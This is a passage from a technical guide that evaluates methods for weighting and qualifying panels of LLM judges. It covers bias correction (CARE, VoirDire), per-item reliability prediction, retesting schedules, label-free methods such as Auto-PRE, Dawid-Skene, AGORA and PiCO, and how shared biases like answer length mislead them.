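These losses are suspiciously low. A plain majority vote on JudgeBench was right on 70.4% of pairs, yet its average loss after the correction was about 0.02. The loss on a pair is at least 0.69 whenever the panel gives the right answer a probability below 50%, so this can have happened on at most about 3% of pairs. Li reports that the correction raised the majority vote's accuracy from 70.4% to 100%.

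A correction of this kind shouldn't be able to do that. It converts one number, such as the share of judges that voted for answer A, into a probability. If the probability always rises with that number, the correction keeps the pairs in the same order and can change decisions only by moving the cutoff between A and B. Suppose A is the right answer for half of the 350 pairs. The majority is wrong on about 104, so it should have wrongly chosen B on about 52 pairs and wrongly chosen A on about 52. Moving the cutoff to correct errors in one group adds errors to the other.

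The result would be easy to explain if nearly all the pairs had the same label. That would happen if the data recorded each vote as "right" or "wrong" instead of "A" or "B", because the correct label for every pair would be "right". A curve that always predicted "right" would then be perfect without using the judges' votes.

Li doesn't state how the labels were coded, but three details in the appendix point to this explanation:

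- For the judges that Li added to the benchmarks, the program randomised the order of the answers and then marked each verdict as correct or not.
- After the correction, the panel's predictions were all above 0.8. With balanced labels, about half of them should have been close to zero.
- More flexible curves had a loss of 0.001 on all four benchmarks. This is the lowest loss possible in the experiment, because Li capped the probabilities at 99.9%. Li attributes it to memorising the calibration data, but memorisation doesn't normally produce perfect predictions on new pairs.

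Li checked that the method fails when random labels replace the real ones. This check doesn't rule out the problem, because random labels are balanced, so a curve that always predicts the same answer would fail on them too.

This is enough reason to discount the calibrated comparison almost entirely until someone repeats it with balanced labels, though it isn't proof. The tiny differences between the full and reduced panels may reflect only how close to 100% each curve could get. The uncorrected results are not affected, because log-odds weights treat the two answers alike. These results favour dropping judges, since the best three on JudgeBench beat the full panel.

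This result is consistent with the successful swaps. JudgeBench's original judges ranged from 54% to 84% accuracy, and a full panel gives a vote to every judge near the bottom of that range. Li and colleagues gave at most two seats to lower-ranked judges, and only when doing so made the panel more accurate.

A sensible compromise is to set a low pass mark that removes judges close to guessing, then choose among the rest by what each adds to the panel. The organisers can measure this by comparing the panel's accuracy on their validation labels with and without each judge. They should be particularly suspicious of a high scorer whose errors closely match another member's, since it may only duplicate that member's vote.

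### Correcting biases that the judges share

The number of effective votes doesn't show why judges make the same mistakes. They may all favor the same irrelevant features, such as length, headings or a confident tone. Adding judges with the same preference won't reduce this bias, and giving more weight to judges that agree with each other may increase it.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from shared biases using only the judges' scores. They assume that a few hidden factors influence the whole panel, one of which is quality. Some judges may also have direct links to each other. For numerical scores, the method works like this:

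1. Calculate the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. This shows how strongly each pair of judges is linked after allowing for the rest of the panel.
2. Split that matrix into a part with few non-zero entries, for the direct links, and a part with a simple overall pattern, for the hidden factors.
3. Take the strongest hidden factor to be quality.
4. Weight each judge by how strongly its scores reflect that factor.

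A second version handles yes-or-no labels and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are known. It then estimates each judge's typical scores for good and bad outputs, with and without the bias, from how the groups vary together. In the paper's tests on 12 benchmarks, CARE reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with earlier methods.

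Its weak point is the third step, because the strongest hidden factor could be length if every judge strongly prefers long answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor when there is doubt.

More ratings from the same judges wouldn't solve the problem. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in a simple model with two equally strong factors, quality and length could be exchanged without changing the pattern of scores at all. They therefore change the irrelevant features on purpose and measure how the judges react. The name comes from the questioning of potential jurors before a trial. The procedure has five steps:

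1. Language models suggest rewrites that shouldn't affect quality, such as adding headings, removing repetition or swapping the order of two answers. A program applies them and rejects rewrites that fail automatic checks.
2. Every judge scores the original and the rewrite. The changes in score form a list, Δ, with one number for each judge.
3. The program averages ΔΔᵀ over all the pairs to get a matrix, G, which records how much each judge's scores move and which judges move together.
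4. It reduces the part of the original scores, x, that follows the same pattern: x̃ = x − α × Gx / λ. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of G, and α sets the strength of the correction from 0 to 1.
5. It chooses the weights, w, that maximise Var(w·x̃) / (wᵀGw + ρ‖w‖²). This favours a combined score that varies between outputs but changes little when only the style does. The constant ρ sets the balance between these two aims.

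Suppose that adding headings raises the scores of judges A and B by one point each and has no effect on judge C. A and B then score a new answer two points above average, and C scores it one point above. With α at 0.5, the correction lowers A's and B's scores to one point above average, so all three judges agree. With α at 1, it lowers A's and B's scores to the average. That removes everything the two judges had in common, including any real quality they both noticed, so a stronger correction isn't always better. On three of their 12 datasets, Shin and Sala's tuning set α to zero, so their method left the scores unchanged and used the rewrites only to choose the weights.

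The next table compares the methods on seven of the datasets. Where Shin and Sala tested both versions of CARE, the table shows the better result.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain average | CARE | VoirDire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Mean error | 1.089 | 0.694 | 0.508 |
| SummEval | Mean error | 0.753 | 0.729 | 0.701 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mean error | 0.981 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| Chatbot Arena | Accuracy | 55.1% | 59.6% | 64.6% |
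| RewardBench 2 | Accuracy | 59.6% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| CivilComments | Accuracy | 71.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| MT-Bench | Accuracy | 61.3% | 59.4% | 62.4% |

VoirDire beat every other method on 11 of the 12 datasets, and CARE did best on the other, CivilComments. The improvement over a plain average was large on Yelp reviews and Chatbot Arena but small on SummEval, HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench. CARE did slightly worse than a plain average on HelpSteer2 and MT-Bench, possibly because its assumption about the strongest factor was wrong there.

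The judges were small open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and stronger judges may have less bias to remove. An accuracy of 65% on pairs is still poor. The main comparisons are with other ways of combining the same judges, so they don't show whether the panel beat its best member. Adding judges didn't always help. On a set of conference papers, VoirDire's average error rose from 1.60 with two judges to 1.86 with eleven.

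VoirDire also needs human labels, although the rewrites don't. Shin and Sala used 10% or 15% of each dataset to choose the kinds of rewrite and the values of α and ρ. They made these choices by averaging over five random splits of the same data, so items in one split's test set could have influenced the settings through another split. This could make the smaller gains look better than they are.

A separate test measured the biases directly by having the judges score answers from 1 to 10, both in their original form and after GPT-4 had added richer formatting or references. With a plain average, formatting shifted the score by 0.51 points and references by 0.33. VoirDire reduced these shifts to 0.30 and 0.23. Fitting it on different styles of formatting or reference still gave at least 60% of the improvement over a simpler baseline, so organisers may not have to anticipate every form of a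 bias.

The full method requires 1,408 extra ratings of rewritten text for eleven judges, four kinds of rewrite and 32 pairs of each kind. But organisers can use the basic idea without the matrix calculations. The news organisation could lengthen 30 summaries without adding information and have an editor confirm that nothing important changed. A judge that consistently scores the longer versions higher than the originals has a length bias. If the whole panel does so, the organisers need a different prompt or different judges, because no set of positive weights will remove the bias.

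## Whether an exam result carries over to new tasks and models

The news organisation's exam tested judges on summaries that six models wrote of its articles. A year later, the organisation may want to grade headlines, check for completeness or evaluate newer models. A judge's provider may also have updated it. Any of these changes can make the original scores and weights wrong.

### New tasks and criteria

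Chu and colleagues' results are evidence against their own suggestion that one well-designed exam can measure a model's general ability to judge, so that the same panel could work on several tasks. With scores from 1 to 5, five models agreed with people on more than 60% of the summary pairs, but three of the five fell below 60% on question answering. FastChat-t5-3b dropped from 63% to 54%. Its log-odds weight would have been 0.53 based on the summaries, more than three times the 0.16 based on question answering.

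Newer models' agreement with human ratings also varies by task. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, ten judges rated summaries and answers produced by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents found by a search. One criterion was groundedness, or whether the source supports what the output says. Gemma 3 27B's groundedness ratings had a Kendall's tau of 0.51 with human ratings for summaries, but 0.06 for RAG answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the ten judges on the summaries but fifth on the RAG answers.

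Results can differ even within one task and criterion. All the judges examined did worse on longer RAG answers than on shorter ones, and the drop was large for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Long answers were more often partly unsupported, and a partly unsupported answer is harder to spot than one that is entirely made up. Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave such answers full marks, so an exam made of short answers would have overrated it.

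### Better models and changed prompts

A judge can become less accurate as the evaluated models improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models as judges on pairs of right and wrong answers to olympiad-style mathematics problems. The answers came from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The researchers then tested the judges on answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%. Accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

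A general-purpose model that has had no such training might lose less. But more sophisticated answers need stronger judges, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *JudgeBench*. An exam made from last year's outputs probably has too few of the convincing mistakes that better models make.

Small changes to the prompt can also change judges' scores. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, leaving out the list of valid scores changed about 30% of the judges' scores by one point. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56 of 495 ratings started or stopped matching the human score. If equal numbers start and stop matching, the exam score stays the same, but the organisers have to rerun the exam to know whether it has.

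### When the exam leaks

Chu and colleagues consider a published exam reusable because training on it won't help a model write better answers. But the panel can become less accurate even if nobody meant to cheat.

If the weakest judge in the earlier panel of five, whose accuracies range from 61% to 74%, has memorised half the exam, it will score about 80.5% and get a log-odds weight of 1.42 instead of 0.45. It and the best judge can then outvote the other three, and the panel's accuracy falls from 80.5% with correct weights to 78.7%. If the weakest judge has memorised all 200 answers, its smoothed weight of 5.30 exceeds the other four weights combined, so the panel's verdict always matches that judge's and is right only 61% of the time.

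Writing about benchmarks with reference answers, Chu and colleagues warn that any public dataset can end up in models' training data and soon become useless for evaluation. This also applies to a published exam for LLM judges.

The organisers should therefore keep their exam private, or add new items and compare each judge's scores on the old and new ones. With 200 old items and 50 new ones, they would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a judge that had memorised half the old items.

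### Jury-on-Demand

If a judge's reliability varies from text to text, a single weight per judge is a crude summary. Jury-on-Demand, the system that *Who Judges the Judge?* introduced in December 2025, predicts each judge's reliability on each item. It works like this:

1. A program calculates about 50 features of each text, such as its length, reading difficulty, number of named people and places, and similarity to topics such as law or sport. For a summary, it does this for both the article and the summary.
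2. The researchers train a separate classifier for each judge, task and criterion. In the training data, a judge's rating is "good" if it is within a set tolerance of the human score and "bad" otherwise.
3. For a new item, each classifier estimates the probability that its judge's rating will be good.
4. The system picks the K judges with the highest probabilities and averages their scores, using the probabilities as weights.

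Suppose the three chosen judges have probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 and give scores of 2, 4 and 4. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives an average of 3.2, while a plain average would be 3.3. The weights are so close to equal that most of any benefit probably comes from choosing the judges rather than weighting their votes.

The researchers chose K and the tolerances on validation data, then measured Kendall's tau with human scores on test data and averaged it over ten random splits. The table compares Jury-on-Demand with the best single judge and with the best of four fixed panels, which included a plain average and a regression.

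| Task and criterion | Jury-on-Demand | Best fixed panel | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: completeness | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Summaries: groundedness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RAG: completeness | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| RAG: groundedness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| RAG: relevance | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The researchers say their system won in all six categories, but their detailed results show a loss on the groundedness of summaries and a tie on relevance.

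The biggest gain, on the completeness of RAG answers, is also the least convincing. The datasets had no human ratings of completeness, so the researchers deleted sentences from reference answers and gave the shortened versions lower scores. The classifiers' inputs included the length of each answer. Even with two useless judges, one that always gives full marks and one that always gives zero, the classifiers could learn to rely on the first for long answers and the second for short ones, so the jury would be scoring length. None of the fixed panels used the text features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting when a judge is reliable. The smaller gain on the groundedness of RAG answers is better evidence, because the researchers took those labels from existing annotations.

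Jury-on-Demand also has far more room to overfit than a panel with one weight per judge. Each criterion needs ten classifiers, and each classifier uses 100 or more features. For summaries, each of the ten judges has two possible tolerances and the jury has eight possible sizes, which makes 8,192 combinations before counting the classifiers' own settings. For RAG answers, the researchers used a single tolerance, so there are only eight combinations. This may partly explain why the system did better on RAG answers.

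The source datasets contained about 4,100 to 9,200 labelled items per criterion, compared with 200 in the news organisation's exam. Even so, the classifiers were only moderately accurate. Given one good and one bad rating from the same judge, most classifiers would assign the good one a higher probability 63% to 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Some features may also let a classifier recognise a dataset without learning anything general about the judge. Two of them, for example, clearly separated Reddit posts from news articles. The researchers therefore left out one dataset at a time during training and tested the system on it. For the relevance of RAG texts, Jury-on-Demand beat the plain average and every single judge on all three omitted datasets. For the groundedness of summaries, it did so on three of four, but scored 0.63 on the fourth, against 0.68 for the plain average.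 Predicted reliability can carry over to new material, but the organisers would need labels from that material to know whether it had.

### How many human labels a judge can save

When a new model arrives, the organisers may want to correct the judges' scores with a few fresh labels. They can have a judge score a large number of the model's outputs, have people label a small random sample, and calculate

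corrected score = average judge score on the large set + average of (human score − judge score) on the sample

Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 outputs. In a sample of 200 other outputs, the judge approves 78% and people approve 72%. The corrected score is 80 − 6, or 74%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much this kind of correction can save. With unlimited judge scores, and with the best balance between the corrected score and the plain average of the human labels, each human label is worth

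1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. They prove that this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the evaluated model. In that case, 200 labels can never be worth more than 400, however many outputs the judge scores.

Suppose a model and a judge each get 90 out of 100 two-choice questions right. At best, the judge catches all ten of the model's mistakes but also rejects ten of the model's correct answers. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. The factor approaches 2 only as the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy.

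The proof assumes that humans and judges both give yes-or-no scores, that the human labels are a random sample, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. The limit doesn't apply when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. But in experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

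The formula also applies to pairwise panels. If two models are equally good and a panel agrees with readers on 80% of pairs, whichever model the readers prefer, ρ is 0.6, and 200 labels are as informative as about 310 would be without the panel. For the 200 labels to be as informative as 400, the panel would have to agree with readers on about 85% of pairs, which is more often than two people typically agree on chatbot answers.

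Skipping the human labels is risky even when the judge is fairly accurate. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly, and the organisers use its answers as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, while Model B gets them right plus 15 more. Model A will score 95 and Model B only 85, because a model loses a mark whenever it is right and the judge is wrong. Real models rarely differ this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers to mark ten leading models, the ranking was still badly distorted.

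A judge's bias can differ between models, so the organisers need labels for each new model's outputs. The bias can also vary within one model's outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that allows different error rates for different kinds of output.

### Close agreement with people can hide a bias

In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), six models reviewed 504 papers submitted to ICLR, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 for agreement with human reviewers, compared with 0.835 for one human reviewer against the others. The measure is one minus the distance from the other reviewers' average, with ratings converted to a 0-to-1 scale. On a ten-point scale, Claude differed from that average by a little over one point and the human reviewer by about one and a half. This measure favours a judge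 that avoids extreme scores, so Claude's higher score doesn't show that it was the better reviewer.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5 rewrite every paper in four styles: native English, non-native English, confident and hedged. They told it to keep the claims, numbers and citations unchanged. The hedged versions had 13.6 expressions such as "may" or "appears to" per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident ones. Each model reviewed one version at a time, and the researchers counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as an acceptance.

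| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the hedged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

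All six models significantly favoured the confident versions, though Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything, so their decisions hardly changed. Native or non-native English made no significant difference to overall scores. Claude accepted only the native version for 7.5% of the papers and only the non-native version for 8.5%, which suggests roughly how often its decision changes by chance. The split of 21.0% to 2.8% is far too lopsided to be explained by chance alone.

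The models seem to penalize hedging more than they reward confidence. The original papers had only 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the confident versions were much closer to them than the hedged versions were. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Claude's average score was 4.68 for the originals, 4.58 for the confident versions and 4.17 for the hedged versions.

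Some of the penalty may be reasonable, since "the method appears to work" is a weaker claim than "the method works." The researchers didn't have people review the rewritten papers, so human reviewers might have reacted the same way.

Hedging affected Claude more than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, but an organiser looking only at agreement with people would have given Claude the most weight of the three. To check for this, organisers could add hedged rewrites to the length test described earlier.

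The test also showed how much a prompt can change a judge's leniency. With shorter review instructions, Claude still preferred the confident versions, but its average score for the native versions rose from 4.3 to as much as 4.7. After such a change, more papers would pass a fixed acceptance threshold, even if their ranking stayed the same.

### When to retest

If only the judge or its prompt has changed, the organisers can rerun the old exam without buying new labels, as long as the items are still private. Reusing the items also removes much of the chance variation between the old and new scores. If 11% of ratings start or stop matching the human labels, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 200-item exam has about a 68% chance of detecting a five-point drop, compared with about 30% for 200 fresh items.

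When the task or the evaluated models change, the organisers need new labels. The next table shows roughly how many new items are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the judge's score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It assumes the judge scored 75% on a 200-item exam.

| Real drop | To show that the judge is below a fixed 75% mark | To show that it is worse than on the first exam |
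|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 480 | No number is enough |
| 10 points | 125 | 365 |
| 15 points | 55 | 85 |
| 20 points | 30 | 40 |

The last column has higher numbers because the judge's first score was also partly luck. No amount of new data can remove that luck, so the organisers can't reliably detect a five-point drop from the score on a 200-item exam.

For the news organisation, a reasonable schedule would be:

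| What has changed | What to do | Fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's version or prompt | Rerun the old exam and the rewriting tests | None |
| A clearly better model to evaluate | Label pairs that include its summaries | 85 |
| A new subject or type of article | Label pairs from the new material | 85 |
| A new criterion | Set a new exam | 200 |
| The exam has become public | Compare scores on old and new items, then replace the old ones | 50, then a new exam |
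| Nothing obvious | Label a random sample of recent work every three months | 40 |

A batch of 40 labels will reveal only a large drop, but four batches a year add up to 160 labels. Even if a judge hasn't changed, there is a 19% chance of at least one false alarm in four checks, so the organisers should label a second batch before removing a judge or changing its weight.

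## Qualifying judges without human labels

The retesting schedule above uses at least 160 human labels a year, and more whenever the task or the evaluated models change. Several methods are designed to work without human labels. Some give judges an exam that a program can mark, and others estimate each judge's reliability from the judges' own ratings. A few researchers have compared such methods directly with a human-marked exam, which gives some idea of what the human labels add.

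### Exams that a program can mark

PRE's label-free variant, which beat having no exam but did worse than the human-marked one, is called Auto-Exam. Chu and colleagues had each candidate judge compare two summaries, then compare them again in the opposite order. A candidate passed if it kept the same preference more than 55% of the time. (For scores, they swapped the article and the summary in the prompt.)

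Auto-Exam's middling result is to be expected, because a judge's consistency only limits the range of its possible accuracy. When a judge changes its preference with the order of the answers, it is right in exactly one of the two orders. If it is consistent on a share c of the pairs, its accuracy can therefore be anywhere from (1 − c)/2 to (1 + c)/2. For a judge that just reaches 55% consistency, the range is 22.5% to 77.5%. A judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

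Auto-PRE adds two more tests. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation*, examine each candidate as follows:

1. The candidate compares pairs of answers in both orders and must be consistent more than 55% of the time.
2. It compares easy pairs, such as a GPT-4 summary against one from the much weaker RWKV, and hard pairs, such as GPT-4 against Claude-1. It fails if it is more confident on the hard pairs. The program reads confidence from the probability of the model's reply or, if that is unavailable, asks the model to rate its own confidence.
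3. GPT-4 changes the subject of a question, for example from Christianity to Buddhism, and another model answers the new question. The candidate must recognise that this well-written answer is worse than a relevant answer to the original question. The pass mark is 70%.

Seven candidates took the exam. The table shows how often each panel agreed with people on pairs.

| Judges | Summaries | Questions | Dialogue | Average |
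|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7% | 78.2% | 80.9% | 77.6% |
| All seven candidates | 74.0% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 74.5% |
| Panel from the order test only | 73.8% | 76.6% | 80.5% | 77.0% |
| Panel from the human-marked exam | 74.2% | 78.0% | 80.9% | 77.7% |
| Panel from all three tests | 74.1% | 78.2% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

Auto-PRE did as well as the human-marked exam, and its exam cost less than $1 instead of about $115. The saving was substantial, since having a panel with GPT-4 judge one full dataset cost about $176 at the researchers' prices.

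The result is less impressive than it looks because only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three tests on the question-answering data. In a panel of two with unequal weights, the judge with more weight decides every disagreement, so the panel predictably scored almost exactly the same as GPT-4 alone. Choosing a judge by its rank on a public leaderboard would also have led to GPT-4.

The relevance test is also a poor guide to how much weight a judge should get, because spotting an answer to the wrong question is much easier than choosing between two relevant ones. On the news data, GPT-3.5-turbo passed at least 93% of the test's comparisons with one of the prompts, while FastChat-t5-3b passed 77% to 87%. But on real pairs of summaries, FastChat agreed with people 69% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo 65%.

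The result of the confidence test can depend on how the confidence scale is worded. ChatGLM3-6B was more confident on the easy pairs, as it should be, when the scale ran from "doubtful" to "absolute", but more confident on the hard pairs when it ran from "null" to "expert". The test also uses human judgments indirectly, because Chen and colleagues used a leaderboard built from people's votes to decide which pairs were easy.

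The automatic exam was worse at removing one known bias. When its panel compared GPT-3.5-turbo with ChatGLM2-6B, it chose GPT-3.5-turbo 52% more often than people did for summaries and 33% more often for questions. For the panel from the human-marked exam, the figures were 43% and 17%. Each comparison used at most 100 pairs, so these numbers are rough.

Automatic tests can still reject bad candidate judges without human labels. With fewer candidates left, the top scorer in a later test against human ratings is less likely to have won by luck. That later test needs just as many labels, though, because all the candidates can judge the same items.

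### Estimating reliability from agreement

If judges err independently, their agreement with each other can be used to estimate their accuracy without human labels. Suppose the correlations between three judges' scores are 0.56 for A and B, 0.48 for A and C, and 0.42 for B and C. Under independence, each figure is the product of the two judges' correlations with true quality. Judge A's correlation with quality is therefore √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42), or 0.8. By the same method, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.6.

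Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method of this kind for medical records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Applied to LLM judges, it works like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. For each judge, make a table of how often it gives each label when the provisional answer is "good", "bad" and so on.
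3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, so that more reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Kohli found that with nine judges, the method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's performance and the performance predicted if the judges' errors were independent, on any of the four tasks. The judges' errors were correlated, which can make the method misjudge their error rates.

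The method also requires many estimates, with 20 free numbers in each judge's table on a five-point scale. It doesn't account for a 4 being closer to a 5 than to a 1.

### AGORA and its break-even point

*AGORA* (December 2026) needs only five numbers per judge on the same scale. It uses a graded-response model, which comes from educational testing:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − β_k)))

Here θ is the output's hidden quality, α is the judge's reliability, and β_k is the judge's threshold for giving a score of k or more. A lenient judge has low thresholds. Suppose a judge's β_4 is 1. If its α is 2, its chance of giving at least a 4 rises from 27% to 73% as quality goes from 0 to 1. If its α is 0.2, the chance rises only from 27% to 31%, so the score is weak evidence of quality.

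The program starts by assuming that all judges are equally reliable and estimates the quality of every output. It then re-estimates each judge's α and thresholds, updates the correlations between criteria, and repeats the process 12 times. A judge's influence on the result is roughly proportional to α².

Estimating these numbers introduces error, so a plain average can be better when there are few items. The break-even number of items is

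N = κ / Δ

where Δ is the accuracy that a plain average loses by treating all judges alike, and κ/N is the accuracy that AGORA loses through estimation error with N items. Accuracy here means the squared correlation with true quality.

The paper works through a simplified case with five judges whose correlations with quality are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The best possible accuracy is 0.793 and a plain average gets 0.744, so the gap between them, Δ, is 0.049. The paper's formula gives a κ of about 1.3, which puts the break-even point at about 27 items. The theory predicts that AGORA will beat the average half the time with 23 items and 90% of the time with 53. If the correlations ranged only from 0.5 to 0.7, the break-even point would be about four times as high.

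These items need ratings from the judges but no human labels, so even a few hundred are cheap. The table below shows correlations with human ratings, averaged over 100 random panels of five judges, each drawn from a pool of ten that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Method | Summaries: 50 items | All 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 items | All 360 | Translation: 50 items | All 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
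| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Average without the judge that agrees least with the others | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average with 50 items and better with all of them, as expected for a method with more parameters. AGORA beat the plain average in every column, by 0.005 to 0.027. On the full datasets, it also did slightly better than the best of the ten judges, which is useful because an organiser without labels wouldn't know which judge that was. Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others gave much of the same benefit on summaries and translation, but less on dialogue.

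The experiments don't include a human-marked exam, so they can't show what labels would have added.

### A judge-aware model for comparisons

For pairwise judging, the usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output a score s and predicts that output i will beat output j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))). *Who can we trust?* (released in February 2026) adds a number for each judge:

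P(judge k prefers i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

A small σ means that the judge responds strongly to differences in quality. If one output leads another by one point, a judge with a σ of 0.5 should prefer it with 88% probability, and a judge with a σ of 2 with only 62%. The method has four steps:

1. Each judge gives a probability that i is better than j, and the program averages the results from both orders.
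2. The program starts with random scores for the outputs and random values of σ for the judges.
3. It adjusts all of them together to fit the judges' probabilities as closely as possible.
4. It ranks the outputs by their final scores.

With eight small open models judging summaries, the method's correlation with human rankings was 0.505. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 0.494 and simple averaging 0.452, so about a fifth of the gain over averaging came from the judge weights and the rest from fitting a single ranking. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight judges, scored 0.504 by itself with the ordinary model. As with AGORA, the main benefit is that nobody had to know in advance which judge was best.

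The paper also reports a variant that used human labels to correct each judge's confidence before fitting the ordinary model. It scored about 0.502, slightly less than the label-free method, even though the labels came from the test data. But the labels corrected only how extreme the probabilities were, whereas an exam would use them to weight the judges by accuracy.

The estimated reliabilities (1/σ) correlated with the judges' agreement with people (0.72), but correlated more strongly with how rarely a judge contradicted itself by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A (0.90). This is worrying because a judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself in this way.

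### PiCO: trusting the models that win

Ning, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PiCO*, assume that models which write better answers are also better judges. Their method applies when the judges are also the evaluated models:

1. Every model answers the same questions.
2. Randomly chosen models compare pairs of anonymous answers.
3. Each win adds the judge's weight to the winning model's score.
4. The program chooses weights that correlate as strongly as possible with the models' scores, so that models that win more also have more say.
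5. It removes the lowest-scoring model from the judges and repeats the process until 60% are gone.

With 15 models, PiCO's rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.84 with human rankings on three datasets. PRE, which used about 7,000 human annotations in this comparison, scored 0.86, 0.86 and 0.83. The annotations gave PRE no visible advantage, although the two methods were close. The largest gap, 0.04, is about what results from moving one model four places.

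The evidence for the assumption itself is weaker. When Ning and colleagues weighted the models by their true human ranking, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than with equal weights. The full method produced a much larger gain, but much of that probably came from removing weak judges. The assumption also has exceptions, such as FastChat, which judged summaries about as well as Claude-1 despite ranking far below it as a chatbot.

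### When most of the judges share a bias

All the methods that learn from ratings can fail when most judges make the same mistake. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and the shorter one in the other 40. Judge D agrees with people every time. Judges A, B and C nearly always choose the longer answer. Each correctly picks the shorter one in only five pairs, and no two of them do so in the same pair.

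A majority vote picks the longer answer in 85 pairs and ties in 15. With coin flips for the ties, it is right 67.5% of the time on average. A simplified Dawid–Skene, with one accuracy per judge, then does the following:

1. It compares each judge with the provisional answers, counting a tie as half a match. A, B and C score 92.5%, and D scores 67.5%.
2. It gives A, B and C log-odds weights of 2.51 and D a weight of 0.73. In the tied pairs, the two judges that chose the longer answer now outvote D and the judge that sided with D.
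3. The new answers favour length even more, so D's estimated accuracy falls again.

The numbers settle here:

| Judge | Real agreement with people | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 65% | 95% | 2.9 |
| D | 100% | 61% | 0.5 |

The weighted panel picks the longer answer in all 100 pairs. It is right 60% of the time, which is worse than a majority vote or any of its members. More unlabelled pairs of the same kind wouldn't help, because the calculation already fits the pattern that best explains the votes, which is answer length.

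The other methods have the same weakness. AGORA would treat length as quality, and its paper warns that it inherits biases shared by all the judges. In PiCO, models that write long answers would win more often and so gain more weight as judges. *Who can we trust?* argues that its method can give more weight to a consistent judge in the minority, which could happen if the majority's preferences were weak or contradictory. But all the judges share one set of scores, so a judge that disagrees with a confident, consistent majority will get a large σ and little weight. The paper acknowledges that, without human labels, no method can tell a biased but consistent majority from a correct minority.

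Milder dependence does less harm. In panels that included two models from the same family, AGORA still beat a plain average 96% of the time. A plain average has no protection against shared biases either, so this doesn't show that the rankings were free of them.

### What a few labels can do

Checking estimated weights takes far fewer labels than fitting new ones. If people labeled 20 random pairs in the example, Judge A would get about 13 right, although its estimated accuracy is 95%. A judge with 95% accuracy would have only about a 1 in 30,000 chance of getting 13 or fewer right.

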